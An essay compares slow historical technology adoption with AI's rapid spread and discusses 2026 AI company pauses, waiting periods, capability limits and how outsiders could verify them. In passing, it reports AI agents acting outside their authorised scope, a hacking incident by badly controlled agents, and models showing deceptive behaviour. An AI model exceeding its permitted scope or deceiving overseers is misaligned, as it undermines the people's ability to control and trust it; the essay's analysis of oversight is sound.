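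Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, yet around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which allowed lighter, single-storey factories with machines arranged in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, so owners of serviceable old ones waited. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motors.

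*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

This lag runs from a technology's invention to its adoption in a given country. The factories David studied lost more time after electricity had reached them, so the two delays can add up. Neither study tested whether slow users held up inventors. With electricity, engineers developed alternating-current motors and steam turbines while most factories still ran on steam.

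### The spread of AI

ChatGPT reached people much faster. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. They needed only a phone or computer, which most of them already had.

Firms have moved more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, about 18 per cent used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of US firms will use AI by early 2031. If it follows a logistic curve towards 100 per cent, it will reach half in late 2029.

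Both figures count users regardless of how they use the technology. A firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI. The first firm is like a factory that bought one large motor but kept its belts. ChatGPT's growth is therefore weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected organisations to change slowly even if applications spread quickly.

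### Whether slow use slows invention

Slow adoption can limit invention because customers pay for the next round of research, but investors can fund that research in advance. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Those investors were paying for use they expected later. If that use failed to arrive for many years, the money would presumably run out, and slow adoption could then limit invention.

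Slow adoption can also hold back improvements that depend on experience, as with self-driving cars, or on sales, as perhaps with Wright's law. These effects are weaker for AI that speeds up AI research, because the developers are its first users.

Slow adoption elsewhere, then, limits AI research mainly by reducing its funding, but in medicine it directly limits what inventions can achieve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. He expects AI to produce so many candidates that they will overload the system. He therefore argues that regulators should decide now what evidence would let them accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, or data on existing patients in place of some comparison groups.

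Amodei bases part of this on a prediction that AI-designed drugs will be safer and more effective than past ones. If regulators relaxed their tests before seeing evidence of this, they would shorten the queue by checking less, as the software company did with its code reviews. Waiting for the evidence would delay some good drugs. In either case, chemists and their AI systems could keep designing new drugs.

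### Why laws and customs fall behind

The sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He thought tools and machines usually change first, and the laws and customs around them adjust later. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery injured growing numbers of American workers in the late nineteenth century, but an injured worker still had to sue under rules from an age of simpler tools. The lag did a lot of harm before workers' compensation laws ended it, and most states passed those laws only in the 1910s. Institutions can close such a gap more easily if the technology does not keep changing while they adjust.

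In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler applied a similar idea to individuals. He used "future shock" to mean the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He drew on research which found that people who had recently been through more life changes, such as a bereavement or a new job, were more likely to fall ill. These are changes in personal circumstances, so the research only indirectly supports a claim about technology.

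David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that acting early is difficult because people do not yet know what harm a new technology will do, although they can still change it cheaply. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply later. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call the gap between fast-changing technology and slow-changing law the "pacing problem".

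Suppose a product's harm becomes visible after two years, and a legislature needs another five to act. People can still change course easily if the product takes ten years to become indispensable, but they are too late if it takes four. Slow adoption therefore gives institutions time to respond. They had much less time with ChatGPT, because its users adopted it far faster than David's factory owners adopted electric power. Outsiders may get no time with a system that AI companies use in their own research. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of that research without anyone outside seeing it.

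Amodei cites Collingridge's dilemma to explain Anthropic's own policy. In 2023 and 2024, the company did not know what form the risks would take, and it feared that early laws would impose useless paperwork and miss the real dangers. In 2025 it therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026, Amodei wanted compulsory testing like that for aircraft, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. By November he also wanted legal limits on how quickly companies could use new models to build their successors. His preferred remedy had changed twice in little more than a year, and he estimates that Congress can take several years to act.

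A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that an enforceable US rule would take four to six years from the start of the process. Even after a law passes, an agency has to get money and staff, then spend one to two years consulting on the details. Legislators can move faster after a disaster. The commenter's example is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed.

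### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers an extreme case of the pacing problem. It argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on matters such as new weapons and the concentration of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's scientific and technical changes happening within ten years, while people think and institutions decide no faster than before.

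The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. If weapons research had been ten times as fast and diplomacy no faster, governments would have signed the treaty after the equivalent of 230 years of weapons research at its actual pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion depends on research speeding up roughly tenfold or more. METR estimates a doubling for Anthropic, and the estimate covers only progress in AI on well-specified tasks. A doubling would still matter to an institution whose procedures were barely fast enough before.

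Institutions can sometimes act faster than the people who run them. American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when the market falls 7 per cent in a day. Officials agreed on this rule beforehand because they could not debate a halt in the seconds available. Chan and colleagues recommend similar preparation for AI, including emergency plans and the careful use of AI systems in government.

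Automatic rules work less well when the defence is physical. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while somebody has to manufacture, deliver and inject each dose of vaccine. In computer security, both attackers and defenders can work at the speed of AI systems. An automatic rule also needs a good measurement to trigger it. A fall in share prices is easy to measure, but nobody has an equally clear measure of how dangerous a model is.

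### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed, including that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself.

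The signatories could answer that no company can slow the whole industry alone. Two companies might both prefer to slow down together, but each would rather race than fall behind. If neither can rely on the other to slow down, both will race, even though people fully control each company. Technology can then outpace people's collective ability to direct it, even if every machine works as its owner intends.

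In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the July hacking incident had shown what badly controlled agents might do once they were more capable. He wanted companies to continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

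He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of deception was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so he thought researchers could use an extra year or two well. Developers learned what to look for only after the technology had become powerful, which is one side of Collingridge's dilemma. The other side is that by then it is too late to change course easily. Whether that is already true here depends partly on who opposes slowing down.

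TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı* reports that President Donald Trump argued a slowdown would give China an advantage and called talk of AI getting out of control a sick conspiracy. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, wanted the United States to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* reports that he also said companies should never ship unsafe products.

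Huang's condition would protect customers, but it does not cover harm a model does inside the company before release. A few weeks earlier, he had come closer to Amodei's position, advising laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

### How much time there is to lose

Trump's objection depends on how far ahead the United States is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. For example, they learn from American models' answers and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. Chinese developers have less to follow when American companies slow down.

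On those figures, a six-week delay would shorten the American lead by at most about a quarter. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying only the public release of models would probably preserve the lead, but it would not slow research inside the companies.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the lead. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to seek an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

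Lifland's own forecasts show how hard it is for institutions to plan. Before METR's report on Anthropic, his median date for AI that could take over AI research was around 2030. Afterwards, TheZvi reports, it was 2027. A government that had relied on his earlier date would have had three fewer years to prepare than it expected. A four-to-six-year process that began in December 2026 would produce a rule between late 2030 and late 2032. Lifland may be wrong again, in either direction, but a legislature cannot wait for forecasters to settle on a date.

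### What the companies paused

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work, each time after AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. Kahn (2026) mentions a two-week training pause that the company described in August. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

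Anthropic acted without such an incident, by Amodei's account. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced several voluntary steps. One was to delay pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning a closer match between what the model does and what people intend. Anthropic also moved staff, more than 100 according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, from improving its models' abilities to safety work. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News reports that they will make up for part of the delay.

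### Waiting periods and ceilings

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit. La Nación adds that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

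The effect of such a rule depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each one had to help build the next and no other work could be done during the wait.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
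| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

At present speeds, the 14-day wait slows the cycle by about 13 per cent, and a 90-day wait would halve the pace. If companies built models nine times as fast, the number of generations would rise ninefold without a wait but only 1.8-fold with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore matters most when development speeds up, as in the situation that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

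The real effect would be smaller because a company could keep using its older models during the wait. Each generation could also bring a bigger improvement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would raise the limits as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew. Under such a rule, the claim that technology can advance only as fast as people can direct it would be true because governments enforced it.

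According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for such limits is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of eight means the model finds the next word as hard to guess as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. It is easy to calculate, but a company can make a model much more capable through later training without lowering its perplexity. Language models already predict text better than people do, so comparing human and model scores would not show how well people understand or can control a model.

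### Who can check a pause

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the companies' temporary changes a good first step, but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions (Fortune, 2026).

Tech Trenches complains more sharply that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. There is some outside evidence for the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the disclosure supports only the claim that Anthropic moved the date. Investors cannot judge whether the company used the time well.

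Evaluators who work inside the companies could help. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give them access similar to an employee's. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have let evaluators in but withheld some of what was promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Without a law, even evaluators with full access could report that a company had broken its word but could not make it stop.

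### Control that arrives late

The pauses show that people can still stop the training of the most advanced models. In Wiener's terms, the off switch worked, but OpenAI's managers used it only after agents had exceeded their limits. The harm was small enough for them to correct their mistake, which might not be possible with more capable agents.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of foresight, but it also suggests that the company's safeguards had fallen behind its own schedule. Anthropic had planned to make its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time AI helped it make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, reports that Anthropic says in its latest filing for its share sale that it has crossed that threshold and is evaluating what this implies. The delay to improve security came at about the same time,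 although Anthropic had planned to have that security ready by then.

These pauses were also the decision of a small group of executives. Users could stop buying the products, and governments could pass laws, but neither made the companies slow down in 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. At the end of November, people could still direct the work in the sense that someone could halt it, but the public could not yet set a pace for the whole industry and check that companies kept to it.

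People might also willingly give up directing AI. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. This disagreement is about who should choose the goals, so a waiting period would not resolve it.

January 2027 will be a harder test of the companies' willingness to slow down. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by then. The six-week delay has cost shareholders little so far. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. If Anthropic kept waiting while a rival overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence that people can choose safety over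 speed when the two conflict.
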